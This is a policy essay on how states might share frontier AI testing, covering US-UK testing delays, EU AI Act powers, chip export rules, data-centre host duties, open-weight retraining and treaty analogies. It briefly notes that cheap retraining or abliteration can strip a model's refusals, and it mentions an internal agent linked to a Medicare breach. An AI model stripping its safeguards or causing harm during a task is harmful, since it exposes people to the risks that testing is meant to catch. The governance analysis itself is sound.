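In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), which cited Politico. The White House wanted to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason, "because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that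 Anthropic had not submitted a model to the UK AI Security Institute.

The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph report. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment on either report, so the exact terms remain uncertain.

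The United States understandably wants to test first. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, its home government will want to repair its own networks before more people have the model. But a delay can leave other governments very little time to test. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to release it on 15 October. If the American review takes the full 30 days, British testers have about two weeks. A country without an agreement starts on the day of release, with the same access as any customer.

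### Testing by market law

A government can also require tests as a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. It applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and places most obligations on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Deployers, such as hospitals or employers that use an AI system in their own work, have far fewer obligations.

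| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The same, and also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
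| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital that uses AI for emergency triage | Follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious problems |

The Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. It is therefore stricter on powerful open models than the American review reportedly is.

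The EU differentiates by role. Malta and France have the same AI law, although France has Mistral and Malta has no frontier developer. Malta doesn't need its own experts in biological weapons because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all 27 member states.

#### What the Commission can demand from a company abroad

An American developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must appoint a representative there. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can then ask for documents, including the results of the developer's own tests.

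The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can demand access through the interface that customers use, or deeper access, including to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion.

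On paper, this is a real right to test. No other group made up mostly of deploying states has one as strong, and the Commission does not need the US government's consent to use it.

#### What the EU has enforced

The Commission has had little time to use these powers. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU lawmakers also moved to postpone most duties on high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, to the end of 2027 or later.

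A fine on a frontier developer before the end of 2026 would have been remarkably quick. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case in December 2023. It is too early to say whether the Commission will make an American developer hand over a model for testing, and Leicht's warning that Washington would retaliate remains plausible.

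#### Where market law stops

The Act has power over developers because they want to sell their models, so it works poorly when a model is not for sale. This explains much of the trouble over Mythos. Anthropic had not put the model on general sale, and the Commission could not yet enforce its rules on any provider, so the EU had to negotiate. The Act also does not cover most research and testing done before a model reaches the market. It would largely not apply to an agent that a developer used only internally, like the one in the Medicare breach.

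If the Commission demands deep access to a model and a US export ban forbids the company to give it, the company can comply with both governments by leaving Europe. This would keep an untested product out of the EU, but European businesses would lose the model, and EU officials would learn nothing more about what an attacker elsewhere could do with it.

Countries with smaller markets have less bargaining power. A developer might accept an intrusive test to keep 450 million potential customers, but would be less likely to do so for Kenya alone. Several countries could improve their position by adopting the same test and recognising each other's results, because the developer would then have to pass only once to sell in all of them.

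### The companies propose a coalition

On 17 June, five days after the American order, the heads of the leading developers had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

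A US-led coalition would have a big practical advantage because the US could open American models to testing. But the US, as the country with the most developers, would also have the most influence over how strictly members tested them. After that week's events, other members would want to know whether Washington could still cut off their access. They might accept Altman's forum more easily if every member could examine the models. If the forum only compared testing methods, it would add little to the safety institutes' existing joint tests.

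Canada supported the coalition, according to Constantin's headline, but was also preparing to depend less on American companies. Earlier in June it had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big developers. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney said the Anthropic order showed a need to "build out and diversify". The European Commission had its own package to support European AI. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the order showed that Europe and Canada could become extremely vulnerable if they lost access to advanced models.

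Building domestic models would make a cutoff less painful, but Europeans still wouldn't know what Mythos could do to their banks. Chatham House doubts that the next advance on the scale of Mythos will come from outside the United States or China. It thinks middle powers can either align with one of the two in the hope of better access or coordinate with each other and bargain as a group. The June order weakens the case for alignment because it barred all foreign nationals, including those from allies such as Britain and Japan. Coordination is the better choice, though even a united group would have to bargain with Washington over any closed model before its release.

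### What a deploying state can promise

A coalition should ask each deploying state only for what it can deliver. The permissions it needs depend on the model and on when it wants to test:

| Task | Whose agreement does it need? |
|---|---|
| Require test results before its ministries and hospitals buy a model | Nobody's |
| Test an open-weight model in depth | Nobody's, once the weights are public |
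| Test a closed model as an ordinary customer | The developer's, which can close the account, and the home state's if it restricts exports |
| Examine a closed model before release | The developer's, and in practice the home state's |
| Examine a model that the developer uses only internally | The same |

The first two tasks are fair entry terms for any deploying state if states without experts can rely on another member's evaluation. The third is reasonable as long as the model remains available. A coalition should not require the last two from a deploying state, because another government could make that state break its promise.

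Suppose Kenya's hospitals use an American model, and Kenya has promised to have each new version tested before the hospitals adopt it. The US government then stops the developer from admitting foreign testers. Kenya should not lose its membership as a result, much as the Montreal Protocol protects a poor country from immediate proceedings when promised money does not arrive. But its hospitals should not adopt the untested version. They could keep using the old one while Kenya asks the other members to raise the matter with the US government.

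The coalition could prevent most such cases with an entry term for developers' home states. It might read: *A member may not stop a developer from giving another member's safety institute access to a frontier model. It may delay access for up to 30 days to conduct its own review.* Under this rule, the United States could still have gone first in September. In June it could have kept Mythos 5 from foreign customers while it dealt with the jailbreak, but would have had to let British testers continue, perhaps on Anthropic's premises.

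The American government might object that it cannot trust every member's institute with a model that finds flaws in American government networks. The coalition could answer this serious objection by limiting early access to institutes that meet agreed security standards. The standards would have to be public, and any member whose institute met them would have to receive access. Otherwise Britain would keep its access through its friendship with Washington, while Kenya would have no way to earn access.

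This rule would remove only obstacles created by the home government. Anthropic or Mistral could still refuse to admit testers, so a stronger version would oblige home states to require their developers to cooperate. The United States might well accept the weaker version first, since it would need no new law from Congress, and the administration has already reversed its request about British testers. Both versions put a duty on home states that deploying states do not have, because only the home state can lift its own export ban or compel a developer based there to open a model to testers before it goes on sale.

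## States that host data centres: duties without a developer

A country without a frontier developer may still host the computers on which foreign companies train or run frontier models. Its government has authority over the site but may know very little about the models there. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are in this position. In November 2026 the United States changed its chip export rules, and the changes affect the two countries quite differently.

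### Malaysia

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, some running and others under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts their combined maximum electricity demand at about 23,500 megawatts. Part of that will go to ordinary cloud services, such as social media and online shopping.

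Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. This gives the government a strong reason to avoid any rule that would drive tenants to Thailand or Indonesia.

Some of the demand comes from Chinese companies that rented advanced chips in South-East Asia after the United States barred them from importing the chips in 2022. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. This is leakage, and it is easier to recognise than leakage under Kyoto because the companies had an obvious reason to go abroad.

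On 24 November the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix and six related companies. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. A host state can therefore act quickly against a named tenant. But Malaysia was working from an American list and did not have to find out what any tenant was computing.

### The United Arab Emirates

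In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt first phase that the Emirati company G42 would build with American partners under a new technology framework between the two governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the deal guarded against diversion of American technology. These terms govern who may use the chips but do not specify how anyone should test the models.

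Chatham House sees the deal as a trade in which the UAE gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and substantial investment. It also warns that the junior partner in such a deal has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

Most of the campus does not exist yet. In late October 2026, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to operate during the year. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

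The UAE is revising its plan for the campus because of the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. That makes sense as a defence against missiles, but it would complicate inspection. Fast cables can let several sites work on one model, so an inspector who visited one site might see only part of the system.

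### The American chip rule of November 2026

The new American rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

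An older rule, which the bureau restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's branch abroad. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also restricts remote access to advanced chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant amount of computing to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, whoever makes the change must get the licence. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within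 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, to continue. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them:

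12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. They would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers much smaller than a frontier developer.

A second part of the rule names five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers now need a licence to send the most advanced chips there, whoever the final customers are, because the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. This is how the rule would apply in Johor:

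| Who receives the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American company, for its own models | No, if the seller files the reports |
| A Malaysian company with only local customers | Yes, because Malaysia is on the list |
| A Malaysian company that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of both the list and the customer |
| An American company that rents the same chips to that developer | Yes, because of the customer |

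The UAE is not among the five. But the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster, and one of those groups has long included the UAE.

#### Diversion is a different danger

The United States thus already treats host states differently. The remote-access part applies to a kind of customer wherever the data centre is, so it differentiates by role. The list of five differentiates by status, and the Commerce Secretary can add to it. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further limits on chips.

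None of this would work well as a testing condition. The foreign company most likely to train a frontier model in Johor is American and exempt from the country licence, but a Malaysian company that wanted chips to run a thoroughly tested model would need one. A high risk of smuggling also doesn't make a country a likely place for dangerous training. The list includes Brazil but not the UAE, which has one of the largest planned sites outside the United States.

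The licensing system could be more useful than the list. It already requires data centres to investigate their customers, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use similar export permissions to require rules on frontier AI. An American programme from October 2024 made it easier for approved data centres to import chips, but the host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Host governments could be asked for a similar assurance about testing.

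Malaysia's reaction suggests what a host might accept. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), its trade minister said that operators should comply with the American rule but also asked Washington to clarify it. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim discussed a separate American demand about chips made in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would let Washington require American companies to export these chips only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing for their own markets.

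That argument was about factories, but it could also apply to data centres. Malaysia would probably accept a testing duty more readily if the duty covered every tenant, including American ones, than if it covered only Chinese tenants.

### What a host state can check

Whether a site is large enough to matter is the easiest thing to check. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which would draw roughly 50 megawatts with servers and cooling. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could in principle support four such runs at once, and newer chips would do more with the same power. A planning office or an electricity company would notice a site of this size long before it opened.

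Customers are harder to check because the company that signs the lease may be acting for another company. In the Johor case, a landlord that checked only its direct tenant would have found Speedmatrix, not Alibaba. Operators therefore need to ask who owns each customer, who pays the bill and who will use the chips.

A host can also estimate whether a tenant could have carried out a large training run. The operator's bills show how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the number of operations. But the bill for 32,000 chips over three months would be much the same whether they were training a model or answering chatbot users. Patterns of power use and data traffic offer some clues, though a determined tenant could disguise them. A sensible rule would therefore require any tenant with enough capacity for a frontier run to declare what it was doing, with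 heavy penalties for lying.

Inspectors could then count the chips, compare serial numbers with import records and look for cables to other sites. If a developer split a training run between Johor and a site in Indonesia, each government would see only half of it. Hosts would have to share their records and count linked sites together as the American rule does.

Abungu and colleagues proposed most of these duties in 2023. They argued that developers could train models far from home because training, unlike running a chatbot, does not need to happen near users. At the time, researchers thought a site needed at least ten megawatts to host an AI supercomputer. They estimated that only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were that large, so governments could realistically have inspected them all.

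Some of the proposed duties have since found their way into law, at least in part:

| Duty proposed in 2023 | Closest adopted rule |
|---|---|
| Data centres check who their customers are | American rules of January and November 2026, aimed at barred customers |
| Developers or data centres report large training runs | An American order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025; the EU's duty to notify models above its threshold |
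| Officials make random inspections | American export officials visit some foreign buyers, but to check where goods are |
| Governments punish failures to report | EU fines on model providers |
| Developers pause a run that reveals serious dangers | Only voluntary promises, such as the Paris Declaration's on shutdown |
| Hosts cooperate with foreign regulators | Malaysia's instructions about the seven blacklisted companies |

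The January rule, published in the Federal Register, covers certain chip exports to China. It requires the recipient to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Customer checks have spread furthest because the United States wants them for its own security and can withhold chips from anyone who refuses. Nearly all the examples come from American or European law, so they are weak evidence that host states would adopt such duties on their own. A host that acted alone would also risk losing tenants to its neighbours. That risk is a good reason to put the duties into a coalition's entry terms, which would bind several hosts at once.

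### What the host cannot check without the developer

Even with perfect records of its data centres, Malaysia wouldn't know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Only tests on the model can show that, and the data-centre operator normally has no right to open its tenant's files. If a host demanded a copy of the weights, someone could also steal them from the host.

The host should therefore have to make sure that a qualified institute tests the model, but not have to run the tests itself. An entry term might read: *A member may not allow a frontier training run on its territory unless the developer has agreed to let a member's safety institute evaluate the model before anyone uses it.* "Anyone" would include the developer's own staff.

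Hosts that only run models for customers need a lighter rule. They could accept another member's evaluation, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when its developer moves it from Texas to Johor. They could then concentrate on protecting the weights.

The training rule has a serious weakness if the United States stays outside the coalition. Suppose OpenAI plans a frontier run in Abu Dhabi, and Washington forbids the company to admit foreign testers. The UAE would have to refuse the run or break its promise. It depends on Washington for chips, so it would probably break the promise. Malaysia would face similar pressure.

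Until the home state joins, a coalition could at least require the host to tell other members that a large training run is planned, who is responsible and when it should end. Other governments would then know which company to question and roughly when to expect the model, though this would not make the model safer. Washington might object to this too, although a notice would reveal far less than a test.

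### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, host states lose much of their importance, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which fits on 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The imaginary university in Nairobi with 24 chips could run it, although Kenya is mainly a deploying state.

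The university could also retrain the model. Abungu and colleagues point to low-rank adaptation, a method that greatly reduces the hardware required. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts their effect. For example, a block of weights with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million numbers. Instead of changing the whole block, the method can train two thin blocks of 8,000 by 16, which together have 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

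Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time, and the university retrains it on a billion pieces of text, each about the length of a short word. By the usual rule of thumb, ordinary retraining would take six operations per parameter for each piece:

6 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10²⁰ operations

The 24 chips could finish this retraining in about nine hours. Even the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which sets some of the lowest thresholds, would restrict further training only above 10²³ operations, over 300 times more than this retraining uses. A computing threshold low enough to cover such retraining would probably also restrict ordinary research.

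Retraining can remove a model's safeguards more easily than it can add new abilities, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model and the retraining only has to stop it from refusing. Adding abilities is difficult. Abungu and colleagues describe Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot built by retraining an open model on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Another AI model judged Vicuna's answers to be 92% as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests of such imitations found that they had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style and had much less knowledge.

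The quality of the original model therefore matters most. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed American model could be available to anyone with a few servers within a year. States that deploy models can use the delay to repair their systems, but only if the first testers share what they find.

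### Who tests a retrained model?

Suppose a Kenyan company takes a Chinese open model, retrains it to advise farmers in Swahili and puts it online. China may have tested the original, but it doesn't know the new version exists. Kenya has legal authority over the company, but a coalition that classifies Kenya only as a deploying state might not require it to test new models.

European law leaves a similar gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is about 100,000 times the computation used in the Nairobi retraining run.

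A rule based on role would make the developer who retrains a model responsible, whichever state it works in. Abungu and colleagues suggested that developers who retrain the most advanced models should assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. Developers with limited resources would face less demanding assessments at first. If the new version was about as capable as the leading models and the assessment found severe risk or great uncertainty, the developer would need official approval to release it.

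This seems about right, provided the first check is cheap. Chatham House points out that open models let countries adapt AI to their own languages without depending on one supplier. An expensive test would discourage that. The coalition could have one institute test each leading open model thoroughly and share the results. Kenya would then need to check only what the retraining had changed. Testers could give both versions the same dangerous requests, in English and Swahili, and compare the answers. If the Kenyan version was no more capable of harm and refused as often, the company could release it. Otherwise, another member's institute could examine it further.

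Only honest companies would comply with a duty to report retrained models to the host state. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to attack a bank won't report it to a ministry in Nairobi, and the work might take only a few hours on rented chips. The developer's home state should therefore require testers to remove a powerful open model's safeguards by retraining it, and judge it by what it can then do, before the developer publishes the weights.

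## What the cases share, where they differ, and which arguments survive

The climate, ozone and nuclear treaties all gave some states lighter duties than others, and several newer AI rules also vary duties. The table compares how each one varies duties and what resulted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states have the lighter duties.

| Case | What divides the classes | Who has the heavier duty | Can a state change class? | What the lighter class gets | Who checks whom | Participation and leakage |
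|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | A fixed list | Industrialised states | Only if it agrees | No targets | Experts review both groups, by different procedures | Wide membership, but no US ratification; some leakage |
| Paris Agreement | A state's own claim that it lacks capacity | Nobody, though rich states should lead | Mostly no fixed classes | Simpler reports | Experts review every state | The US left twice; targets differ, so leakage is still possible |
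| Montreal Protocol | Use of chemicals per person, among developing countries | Richer states, which act first and pay | Yes, but few ask to leave the lighter class | Extra years and money | States report; scientists measure the air | 198 parties; production grew where states had extra time |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | States without weapons | Practically never | Its weapons, and a choice of sites to open | The IAEA checks civilian material, fully only in states without weapons | Nearly every state; four nuclear-armed states outside; some secret programmes |
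| EU AI Act | A company's role | Providers of the most powerful models | No classes of state | Lighter duties for deployers | The European Commission checks those providers | Binds 27 states; too early to judge leakage |
| Paris Declaration | An actor's role | Developers | No classes of state | Fewer firm promises | Nobody | Nine governments, without the US or China |
| American chip rule | The customer's headquarters, and a list of five countries | Sellers to Chinese customers or listed countries | Only if Washington decides | Chips without a country licence | American officials check exports | Other states had no say; Washington wrote it to stop leakage |

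In all three treaty regimes, states rarely left the class with lighter duties. The IAEA's revised small quantities protocol is better in this respect because its exemption ends automatically.

Treaty drafters have generally planned more for dissatisfied members than for changing circumstances. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed older agreements, including these three regimes, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mostly set out how a single state could leave.

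### Three treaties, three directions

The three treaties put the heavier duty on different states, so a negotiator could find a precedent for almost any position on AI. Kyoto put the heavier duty on the industrialised countries that had contributed most to climate change. Montreal gave every state the same duty, but on different dates and with the richer states paying. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors look most closely at the states without nuclear weapons.

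The Paris Agreement kept a little of Kyoto's approach. As Abungu and colleagues point out, Article 4 calls on developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts.

The nuclear imbalance is larger than one would guess from the phrase "voluntary offer." Among the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA reported three facilities each in China, France and Britain for 2019, and one each in Russia and the United States, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The United States then had more than 90 power reactors. The project's *Hiroshima Report 2024* notes that the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these five states.

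If a coalition copied the Kyoto Protocol, the United States and China would have to test their models, but Malaysia would not have to test a model trained in Johor. If it copied the Montreal Protocol, Kenya would have to do the same testing as the United States, starting a few years later. If it copied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Kenya would have to open its data centres to inspectors, while the United States could choose which models to show them. These rules conflict, so the choice between them has to depend on the reasons behind each treaty.

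Kyoto's main reason for treating states differently was their past contribution to the problem, which is a weak reason for AI because most old models do no further harm. Montreal's reason was states' differing capacity, which carries over well to building safety institutes. The nuclear treaty exempted five states partly because they could lawfully have weapons, which has no equivalent in testing, and partly because they were too powerful to refuse. The argument from power certainly applies to AI, but it only explains why states with frontier developers might get lighter terms, not whether those terms would be safe.

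Membership figures are also a poor measure of success. Kyoto had 193 parties by 2010, according to *Kyoto and Trade*, but most had no emissions target. Montreal's 198 parties are more impressive because every one eventually had to give up CFCs.

### What does not carry over to AI

Frontier AI has few developers, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks frontier rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Their equipment also comes from unusually few manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, while each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59.

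The small number of developers makes supervision easier than it was for CFCs, but it also makes a refusal more damaging. Kyoto could reduce some emissions without the United States, whereas a testing coalition would miss most of the models it was created to test if the United States stayed out. The argument assumes, as Belfield does, that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power, which limits how many developers can build them.

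**Private ownership.** Companies own most frontier models, so a state may need their cooperation to keep a promise of access. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that they repeatedly named the role of private industry as a difference between nuclear technology and AI. But governments can still restrict private developers. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" based on criteria the administration had not specified.

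**One model served worldwide.** A good test of a model in California is useful to every country that uses the same version, whereas closing a CFC factory in India did nothing about one in China. Fifty governments therefore don't need to repeat the same biology test. Electrical standards are a better precedent here than the three treaties. Trager and colleagues report that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which manages a system of recognised tests for electrical goods, forbids participating countries to duplicate one another's testing. An AI coalition should not go quite that far, since the safety institutes found in joint exercises that a model's behaviour can vary by language.

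Testing a model late is much less useful than cutting CFC production late, because published weights can be copied quickly and nobody can recall them. The developers that signed the Paris Declaration also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, according to the version published by the Government of the Netherlands.

Hatz defends nuclear comparisons despite such differences because a policy that failed for nuclear weapons can still serve as a warning. That is fair, and the treaties are most useful here as warnings. But each treaty is a single case, and we can't observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

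### Which claims have evidence behind them

Some claims in this debate are based on things that have happened with AI, while others are based only on analogies to chemicals, carbon or uranium.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A home state can cut off foreign users and testers | Direct evidence from the American order of June 2026 |
| A foreign institute can test a closed model before public release | Direct evidence from Britain's tests of Mythos, with the developer's consent |
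| A model can do harm abroad before its release | Direct evidence from the Medicare breach |
| States seldom give up lighter duties | Evidence from the treaties; analogy for AI |
| Developers will move training to avoid tests | Mostly analogy with Kyoto |
| Money and extra time will bring poorer states in | Analogy with Montreal, where trade threats also played a part |
| Permanent classes will cause resentment | Analogy with the nuclear treaty, supported by current complaints about dependence |

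The claim that developers will move elsewhere matters most because companies use it to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with little oversight. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but its warning could still be true.

Economists have good evidence of the same effect in climate policy. Aichele and Felbermayr found it under the Kyoto Protocol. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* summarises a 2023 study that found carbon taxes caused leakage, particularly in countries more open to trade. It also cites research that found leakage from the EU's emissions trading system.

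None of these studies can predict how many developers would move to avoid a test. Carbon taxes add to the cost of every tonne of steel, while a test adds a mostly fixed cost to a model that may serve millions of customers. Chinese companies' renting of chips in Malaysia is closer evidence, but they were avoiding a ban on buying the chips, which is a much stronger reason to move than a test. It seems sensible to guard against leakage without treating it as a reason to drop testing.

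### Five questions for any set of terms

A testing condition first has to cover the places where danger arises, including the developer's offices, the data centres and any company that retrains a powerful model. The people harmed may live elsewhere. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, notes that many developing countries are especially exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their networks have weak defences. That is a good reason to give these countries a say in what testers look for, but not to make them do the testing themselves.

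**The ability to test** does not match the division between home states and other states. Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes but little legal power over the American developers whose models it tests. Even the United States lacked most of what OpenAI's proposed federal framework would need to function, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Institute found the framework's provisions for overriding state laws much more detailed than its methods of measurement, thresholds or plans for bodies to do the assessments.

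Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that real inclusion means enabling developing countries to evaluate models and regulate purchases, which is harder than adding them as signatories. They recommend mutual recognition of testing tools and phased rules for countries with little capacity. These measures would help a deploying state much more than an exemption from testing.

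**The line between classes** also has to remain valid over time. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant AI systems released in 2022, in which the United States had 16, Britain 8 and China 3. South Korea was not among the ten countries shown. By 2025 a similar list included many more Chinese systems and several South Korean ones. The two lists may have used different criteria, so the growth is uncertain. Still, a coalition that had fixed its classes in 2022 would probably have ranked Britain above China.

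Finke cites estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's and that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build. A host could therefore become important to frontier training between two annual meetings, so a review every five years, as under the nuclear treaty, would be far too slow.

**Lighter terms can attract members or open gaps in testing**, depending on which requirements are relaxed. Giving a state more time to hire evaluators creates no gap if another institute does the testing meanwhile, but allowing a frontier model to go untested immediately creates one.

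The hardest question is whether **home states would accept outside testers**. These states increasingly accept testing itself. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) cites the voluntary American review and a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia that requires developers to test for extreme risks before release. But a government that wants its own experts to examine a model may still refuse to let a rival's experts examine it.

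The record on outside inspection is mixed. Ryan notes that in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention. Trager and colleagues report that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, so the fear of spying has some precedent. However, Britain has repeatedly tested American models, though it is a close ally and had the companies' consent.

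### How the four positions compare

| Question | Same conditions for all | Heavier for home states | Privileged home states | Duties that follow the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they cover the danger? | Yes | Mostly, but they miss hosts and retrained models | No | Yes, if somebody reports the activity |
| Do they fit who can test? | Only if states share tests | Partly | Partly, but the ablest governments may favour their companies | Only with shared tests and paid help |
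| Does the line last? | There is no line | Poorly | Poorly | Yes, because duties move with the work |
| Do they attract members without opening gaps? | Few gaps, but costly for poor states | Attractive to others, with gaps for new developers | Attractive to home states, with the largest gap | Few gaps, but poor states need help |
| Would home states accept outside testers? | Unproven | Unlikely if others owe nothing | They would not have to | Unproven, but easier than under a named list |

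#### The same conditions for all

The best argument for equal conditions is that developers couldn't move to a member state with looser ones, and states wouldn't have to argue over which of them count as having frontier developers. Frontier developers themselves might support equal conditions. Trager and colleagues note that some believe American industry backed the Montreal Protocol partly because companies facing strict rules at home wanted foreign competitors to face them too. A frontier developer that had to admit testers in California might likewise want competitors in Abu Dhabi to admit them.

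Equal conditions do not make sense if every government has to perform the same tasks. If every member had to run its own full set of tests, Kenya would spend scarce money repeating work that Britain had already done, and it might not get access to the model anyway. The argument for equal conditions survives if they mean a common standard, under which no member may allow an untested frontier model to be trained and used, or buy one for its hospitals.

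#### Heavier conditions for developer home states

Only a home state can lift its own export ban or order its developers to hand over training records. Home states also tend to have more money. Cai and Guan cite Stanford University figures showing $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Civil society groups also argue from responsibility. According to Third World Network, the two networks that want common but differentiated responsibilities for AI also want the UN dialogue to address corporate impunity.

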